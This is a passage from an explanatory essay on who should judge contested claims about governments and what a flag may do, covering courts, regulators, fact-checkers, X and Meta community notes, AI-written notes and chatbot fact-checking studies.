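| (c) Brother's share | No, nobody has shown that it is false | Possibly, the reputations of the mayor and the brother | No, city hall can publish the ownership records |
| (d) Harsh opinion | No, it makes no factual claim | No, mayors have to put up with criticism | No |

If the city replaced this law with a ban on "posts that may lower confidence in the mayor", every answer in the second column might change to "yes". The answers in the other two columns would stay the same, so removing (b) or (d) would still breach the treaty.

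The legal systems differ most on the story about the brother (c). Suppose the inquiry had found that he owned nothing, and that the author had honestly believed he did. In the United States, the mayor could not win damages from her without proving that she was at least reckless, and the UN committee would want other countries to avoid punishing her too. In Singapore, she would have to post the correction, because her honest belief would not make the statement true. That seems reasonable once an inquiry has reported, but a minister there could also have ordered the same notice in the first week, based on the firm's denial.

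## Choosing who judges and what a flag may do

In the week that the story about the mayor's brother (c) appears, only the building firm, and perhaps city hall, can say who owns the firm. Someone still has to decide what to tell the post's readers and whether the post stays up. A designer can give these two decisions to different people. For example, a fact-checker might judge the claim, but only a court could order the post's removal.

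| Judge of a claim about a government | Independence from that government | Speed | Expertise | How people can challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry | None | Hours or days | Holds many of the records | Appeal to the minister or a court |
| Independent regulator | Depends on who appoints and funds it | Days or months | Can hire specialists | Appeal to a court |
| Court | Good where judges are secure in their posts | Months or years | Tests evidence from both sides | Appeal to a higher court |
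| Platform | Partial, since governments regulate it | Seconds or days | Knows its users, seldom the local facts | The platform's own appeals, sometimes an outside board |
| Fact-checkers | Usually good, though funders can press them | Often days | Research and interviews | Published reasons, corrections |
| Crowd of users | Good unless organised groups join | About a day | Varies with the subject | More ratings, seldom an appeal |
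| Language model | Depends on its maker and its sources | Seconds or minutes | Broad, but weak on unpublished facts | Often no route at all |

### Ministries, regulators and courts

City hall could settle the story about the brother within an hour by publishing the ownership records, if it holds them, but it also has the most to lose from the answer. Singapore's ministers can rule on claims about their own departments. India's fact-check unit would have judged claims about the government it belonged to, but a court struck down the rule authorising it.

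A regulator is independent only if politicians can't easily replace its members or cut its budget. Staff at Russia's regulator, Roskomnadzor, compiled weekly reports on criticism of the president. Courts in many countries are better protected from political pressure, and they hear both sides and give reasons. But Singapore's courts took almost 22 months to cancel part of one correction order. Courts are therefore well suited to deciding whether a post must be removed permanently, but too slow to advise people reading it today.

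### What platforms get wrong

Platforms can act within seconds, on a scale that no court could match. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave worldwide figures for the precision of the company's removals for the first time. More than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct, according to The Post Millennial's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes*, and Meta wrongly removed fewer than one in 1,000 of all posts. Users publish hundreds of billions of items in a quarter, so even a rate of one in 1,000 would mean 100 million mistakes for every 100 billion items.

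Meta graded its own work, and the figures combine results for all its rules. Precision could be much lower for posts about politicians, where reviewers have to judge context. A platform also has business with the governments its users criticise, so its policies may change when the government does.

### The dispute over fact-checkers

Outside the United States, Meta still pays independent organisations to check posts. The Oversight Board's March 2026 opinion, *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, describes the arrangement. Fact-checkers choose what to examine and publish a verdict. Meta then puts a notice on posts they rate false, altered or partly false, and may show those posts to fewer people. A post's author can appeal.

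Opinions are exempt, which protects the harsh post about the bridge (d). Politicians' speech is also exempt, so fact-checkers could rate a resident's claim about the mayor's brother but not the mayor's denial, even if the denial were false.

According to OPB's *Meta replaces fact-checking with X-style community notes* (2025), when Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States in 2025, it said that expert fact-checkers had their own biases and checked too much. Its complaint about what they chose to check is hard to refute, because the fact-checkers Sehat and colleagues interviewed mostly selected claims case by case.

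Fact-checkers' ratings are more consistent on clear cases than their critics suggest. In *Checking how fact-checkers check*, Lim (2018) compared two American organisations and found good agreement on outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but much less on statements in between. In *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*, Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023) found 749 claims that both Snopes and PolitiFact had rated, and only one real conflict after allowing for differences between the rating scales. A platform could meet much of the criticism by penalising only posts rated plainly false and using "partly false" ratings just to inform readers.

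LatamChequea (2025), a network of Latin American fact-checkers, argues that its members add information and do not censor or remove anything. That is true of the fact-checkers, but Meta reduced the reach of posts because of their verdicts, so an author could reasonably experience a verdict as a penalty.

Professional fact-checking is also slow. During the 2022 American midterm elections, the median professional fact-check came out four days after a false story first appeared. Once a verdict exists, though, software can copy it to every matching post. Meta reported putting fact-check labels on 49.34 million pieces of content in the European Union in 2025.

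### How Community Notes picks a note

If X's Community Notes published whatever most raters liked, the larger political camp would win every time. The method in *Birdwatch* (2022), named after the pilot version, instead looks for notes that people rate helpful even though they usually disagree. It predicts each rating as

rating = μ + i_u + i_n + (f_u × f_n)

Here μ is the average tendency to rate notes helpful, and i_u is how generous a particular rater is. f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints, which the program works out from past ratings. Their product is high when the rater and the note are on the same side. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's helpfulness to people of any viewpoint. X shows the note if i_n reaches 0.40 and the note passes some further tests.

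Suppose 90 supporters and 10 opponents of the mayor rate two notes on the invented bribe (a). One note links to bank records that disprove the payment. The other praises the mayor and calls the author a liar. Let μ be 0.3, let every rater be equally generous (i_u = 0), and put supporters at +1 and opponents at −1 on the scale.

| Note | Supporters who find it helpful | Opponents who find it helpful | All raters | Viewpoint (f_n) | Helpfulness (i_n) |
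|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank records | 81 of 90 | 7 of 10 | 88% | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Praise for the mayor | 90 of 90 | 2 of 10 | 92% | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The note with the bank records has an average rating of 0.9 among supporters and 0.7 among opponents. Solving 0.9 = 0.3 + i_n + f_n and 0.7 = 0.3 + i_n − f_n gives i_n = 0.5. The note that praises the mayor would win a simple vote, but only the note with the bank records has an i_n that passes 0.40.

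The program also lowers the scores of notes with few ratings. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates that this works roughly as if every note started with nine ratings of zero helpfulness:

adjusted score = i_n × number of ratings ÷ (number of ratings + 9)

With 100 ratings, the note with the bank records still scores 0.46. With 20 it would score 0.34, and X would not show it, because it needs 36 ratings to reach the required 0.40. The adjustment makes it harder for a few friends to publish a bad note, but it also holds back good ones. Laprevotte examined about 530,000 unpublished notes that had passed every test except the helpfulness score, and found that a third would pass if they received enough further ratings like the ones they already had. Many never get those ratings because raters move on.

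### When agreement fails

Many accurate notes never appear because either camp can reject good evidence. The Oversight Board cites a study which found that when someone had proposed an accurate note for a misleading post on X, users never saw the note in 74% of cases.

The camps can also agree on something false or harmful. Two camps that disagree about taxes may share a prejudice against a minority, and both could then approve a hostile note about that minority.

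*Two Fault Lines* (2026) notes that X's model places everyone on a single scale. That scale may not fit a local dispute. If the model has learned to separate national conservatives from national liberals, and the mayor has admirers in both groups, a note defending the mayor could look like agreement between opponents even if only the mayor's admirers liked it.

Organised groups can also exploit the method. Simulations suggest that 5% to 20% of raters, acting together, could suppress helpful notes of their choosing. In a small city, where few people rate notes, a mayor's party might find enough volunteers to do this.

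Even without sabotage, X publishes only about 9% of proposed notes, on average 26 hours after the post. By then, roughly 80% of the engagement with the post has usually happened. Notes do influence the people who see them, and several studies found that they cut reposts by 45% to 62%. The low coverage and delay are worst in a crisis. During the riots after the 2024 Southport attack, only one of the 1,060 posts published by five prominent accounts that had spread false information received a note.

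Laprevotte's proposed rule would publish a note once its ratings were stronger than those of enough previously published notes. On past data, it would have added almost 36,000 notes, but the notes that both it and the existing system published would have appeared a median of only 0.9 hours sooner. Better scoring could therefore improve coverage considerably and still leave notes too slow to help during a riot.

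### Meta's change from experts to users

Meta announced on 7 January 2025 that it would replace its American fact-checking programme with notes chosen by a version of X's algorithm. Testing began that March, and notes appeared publicly three weeks later. By September 2026 the notes programme had more than 1.4 million contributors and over 50,000 notes, according to the Buenos Aires Times' *Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America* (2026).

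In *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, Mündges (2026) compares those 50,000 notes with the 49.34 million labelled items in Europe. The gap overstates the difference in human work, because one fact-check can be used to label thousands of copies, while each copy needs its own note. But the number of labelled copies is what matters to readers. Meta could also use software to match notes to copies, but a wrong note would then spread as the Colombian cartoon's wrong listing did.

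Indicator's *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact checking* looked at Instagram posts that the news agency AFP had fact-checked in the United States since April 2025. It found that 3.0% carried a note, compared with 20.5% on X. Meta answered that its notes now label twice as many posts a day as American fact-checkers did. Both figures can be right, because users and fact-checkers choose different posts. The low overlap doesn't prove that users chose badly, since Meta had objected to the fact-checkers' choices. But the posts without notes included false claims about children's vaccines and voter fraud in New York, which are hard to dismiss as trivial.

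One clear advantage of notes is that users can attach them to politicians' own posts, which were exempt from Meta's fact-checks. Residents could therefore correct a false denial by the mayor.

In September 2026 Meta began testing notes in 16 Latin American countries and said it hoped they would end the need for fact-checkers there. The Oversight Board (2026) urged Meta not to treat notes as a direct replacement, partly because note writers often rely on fact-checks as evidence. If Meta stops funding fact-checking, they may lose some of that evidence.

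### Notes written by machines

Since September 2025, X has let outside developers run programs that propose notes, while people still do all the rating. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, report that the largest program, which belongs to X's own team, wrote 52% of the notes X showed in June 2026. The number of notes shown each day, whether written by people or programs, rose by 86% in the first year. When X's program and another writer both proposed a note on a post, the program was first 60% of the time.

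AI-written notes seem to be of good quality. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own program on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 that people wrote on the same posts. Raters on the left, in the centre and on the right all rated the program's notes helpful more often than the human ones, though the difference was smallest on the right. A smaller share of the program's notes reached the public (13% against 18%), probably because X gave the program access to posts later and its notes collected fewer ratings.

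Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* objects that a few operators now hold power that was supposed to belong to users. Raters can still limit that power by rejecting what the programs write, but they can't rate a note that no program proposes. X's program estimates which posts are likely to get a successful note and skips many of the others to save raters' time. It probably skips bitterly disputed accusations against politicians, because the two camps are least likely to agree on them.

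### A language model as the judge

X's notes rely on people to judge claims, but a chatbot can judge them itself. In an experiment from July 2026, He, Horne and Nevo (*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, 2026) tested whether people listen to a chatbot whose politics differ from theirs. They built a left-leaning and a right-leaning chatbot from GPT-5.1, instructed each to reflect its side's principles, and let it search only that side's news outlets and some fact-checking sites.

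Across two studies, 705 Americans used a five-point scale to rate their trust in eight political headlines, half of them false. They then questioned a chatbot about the headlines and rated them again. The 412 people in the first study used two chatbots, and the 293 in the second chose one of them. The table shows the average change in trust.

| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | First study | Second study |
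|---|---|---|---|
| True | Correct | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | Wrongly called false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False | Correct | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | Wrongly called true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

The chatbot's politics made little difference. The main exception was true headlines that favoured the other side, where a politically distant chatbot raised trust less. People also believed the chatbot's mistakes, and wrongly calling a true headline false lowered trust about as much as a correct verdict raised it. A chatbot that rejected the accurate report of the rigged tender (b) could therefore do real damage to the reporter's credibility.

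The chatbots made fairly few mistakes. The left-leaning one judged 88% to 91% of headlines correctly, and the right-leaning one 80% to 91%, depending on the study and whether the headlines were true. But both had access to human fact-checks, and most of the false headlines came from fact-checking sites. The story about the mayor's brother would be harder to judge in its first week, before anyone has published a fact-check. The experiment measured trust immediately after the conversation, so it can't show how long the effects lasted.

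Given a choice, 89% of liberals and 64% of conservatives picked the chatbot aligned with their own politics. Matching chatbots to users' politics might therefore make fact-checks more popular without making them much more persuasive.

Governments can indirectly influence a chatbot that judges rumours. *How Governments Worldwide Are Shaping What AI Can Say About Politics* (Calvet-Bademunt, 2026) draws on a study of 12 countries and regions, where governments often used existing laws, such as those on national security, to control what models say. A city that replaced its press office with a chatbot as the judge of rumours would need to know which laws the chatbot's maker was trying to obey.

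### What people say they want

Kozyreva, Herzog and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation*, asked 2,564 Americans what they would do about posts that denied an election result, the Holocaust, climate change or the safety of vaccines. Most would remove such posts, especially when the consequences were severe or the author had posted misinformation before. They were less willing to suspend the account than to remove the post, and Republicans were less willing than Democrats to do either. The posts were all false, so the answers do not support removing true reports that embarrass a mayor.

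In *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*, Martel, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) asked 3,000 Americans to rate hypothetical moderation panels. Participants saw experts as more legitimate than ordinary users or a computer algorithm. But they rated panels of ordinary people about as legitimate as experts when the panels were large, politically balanced, knowledgeable and able to discuss the case. Republicans trusted experts less than Democrats did, but still preferred them to an ordinary panel without those features. Neither Community Notes nor a typical fact-checking desk closely resembles a panel with those features, because users rate notes without meeting and fact-checkers seldom publish their politics.

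### How sure to be before acting

In the United States, Meta moved the judgement from expert fact-checkers to users and at the same time dropped the penalty, since a user's note does not reduce a post's reach. It could have dropped only the penalty, which would have met the complaint about censorship without losing the fact-checkers' work.

The right penalty depends on how often flags are wrong and how much a wrong one costs. If a correct flag brings a benefit B and a wrong flag a cost C, acting does more good than harm when

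precision > C ÷ (B + C)

The costs below are rough judgements, with the benefit of a correct flag set at 1 in each row.

| What the flag does | Cost of a wrong flag | Precision needed | Who should confirm it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends the claim to a fact-checker | 1/9 | 10% | Nobody |
| Prompts an official reply | 1/4 | 20% | The office replying, from its records |
| Puts a label on the post | 4 | 80% | Fact-checkers or a politically mixed crowd |
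| Reduces the post's reach | 9 | 90% | Fact-checkers, with a right of appeal |
| Removes the post | 19 | 95% | A court, or trained reviewers applying a narrow rule |
| Refers the author to the police | 99 | 99% | A lawyer outside the office concerned |

The classifier in the earlier example has a precision of 15.8%, so it could only send claims to fact-checkers. Meta's removals, about nine in ten of which were correct, would fall short of the precision required for removal. Someone who values free speech more would treat a wrong flag as more harmful, and someone who runs a flood-warning service might treat it as less harmful.

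Human review can make a weak classifier's flags precise enough to justify more of the actions in the table. Suppose fact-checkers examine 1,000 flagged posts, of which 158 are false and damaging. If they confirm 90% of those and mistakenly confirm 2% of the rest, they end up with 142 correct flags and 17 wrong ones. Precision rises from 16% to 89%, which is enough for a label and almost enough for reduced reach.

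In the first week of the story about the brother, a label could say only "unconfirmed". The classifier does not need to be very precise if a flag only prompts an official reply, but the reply has to be true.

Referring someone to the police also requires a suspected crime, such as a threat. Even if a system detected falsehoods perfectly, that would not justify reporting a resident who had made an honest mistake about who owns a building firm.

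In October 2020 Facebook limited the reach of a newspaper story about Hunter Biden, whose father was running for president, before fact-checkers had reviewed it. Platformer's *Meta just flipped the switch that prevents misinformation from spreading* reports that the few hours of limited distribution became a Republican cause, and that Meta later stopped reducing the reach of posts awaiting a verdict. Platformer objects that this gave hoaxes more time to spread. Both policies have drawbacks, but an unchecked flag is a poor reason to limit an accusation against a candidate's family shortly before an election.

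### Testing the safeguards

Rules that sound protective may not have prevented the failures already on record.

| Safeguard | A failure to test it on | Would it have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Officials may not judge claims about their own office | Authorities reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for an accurate warning | Probably, if an outside judge could have seen hospital records |
| A flag requires a false claim and a specific harm | Russian staff collected criticism of the president | Only with an independent judge, since they also called true reports "fakes" |
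| Satire and opinion are exempt | Meta's software removed a cartoon of police violence | Only if reviewers applied the exemption before listing the image |
| Authors get notice and an appeal | 98% of appeals over that cartoon succeeded | Partly, since each appeal restored only one post |
| Platforms publish government requests | Users in *Murthy v. Missouri* could not link officials to removals | Yes for written requests, less so for phone calls |
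| Outsiders audit the system | The Russian centre counted only errors its own operators noticed | Yes, if the auditors chose the sample |
| The rule expires unless lawmakers renew it | England kept its 1275 false-news offence until 1887 | Yes, unless renewal became a formality |

Appeals work best when a successful appeal corrects the rule or list that caused the mistake. Meta currently offers no appeal against notes on its platforms, although it is considering letting authors ask for more ratings. A note based on a misreading of a joke about a mayor can therefore stay attached to the joke.

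Meta already publishes reports on removal requests from governments, including one for Türkiye that gives the number of requests and their outcomes. To test whether governments abuse these requests, outsiders would also need the text of each request and the post it concerned, with private details removed. They could then see whether a ministry mostly reported posts promoting dangerous cures or posts by its critics.

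Outside audits depend on what platforms disclose. X publishes its notes, ratings and code, so Laprevotte could replay its decisions under a different rule. Meta gave the Oversight Board only high-level figures, in confidence. In its *Community Notes PAO*, updated in June 2026, Meta agreed only in part to report on how it chooses countries for the programme. By September the board was still waiting for the first report, and Meta had begun its Latin American tests.

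### Emergencies and capture

The safeguards take time, and people may get hurt before a fact-checker has finished checking. The false story about the Southport attacker was circulating within two hours, and no court, fact-checking desk or crowd of raters is likely to work that fast.

A platform could prepare for this by listing a few kinds of claim that lead to violence or stop people reaching safety, such as claims about who carried out an attack or whether a shelter has closed. When one appears without a source, staff could label it "unconfirmed" and limit its spread for 24 hours. The limit would lapse unless an outside judge renewed it. The list would exclude claims about how officials behaved. The invented bribe could then circulate freely during a riot, which is a real drawback, but a post urging people to attack the mayor's house would break the law whether or not the bribe was real.

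Capture is harder to plan for, because a body can lose its independence while its rules stay the same. Meta pays many of the fact-checkers who judge posts on its platforms, and reportedly renewed their contracts for 2026 with less funding. It also funds the Oversight Board. A government could dismiss the head of a misinformation regulator, as President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

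Limiting a judge's powers reduces what anyone gains by capturing it. If the mayor's allies took over a fact-checking group that could only publish verdicts, residents could still read the tender documents and disagree, but they might never find those documents if the group could remove posts. A platform could require two unrelated judges, such as a fact-checking group and a politically mixed panel, to agree before it reduced a post's reach. That would make capture harder but decisions slower, so it could not apply to the 24-hour limit, which therefore has to end automatically.
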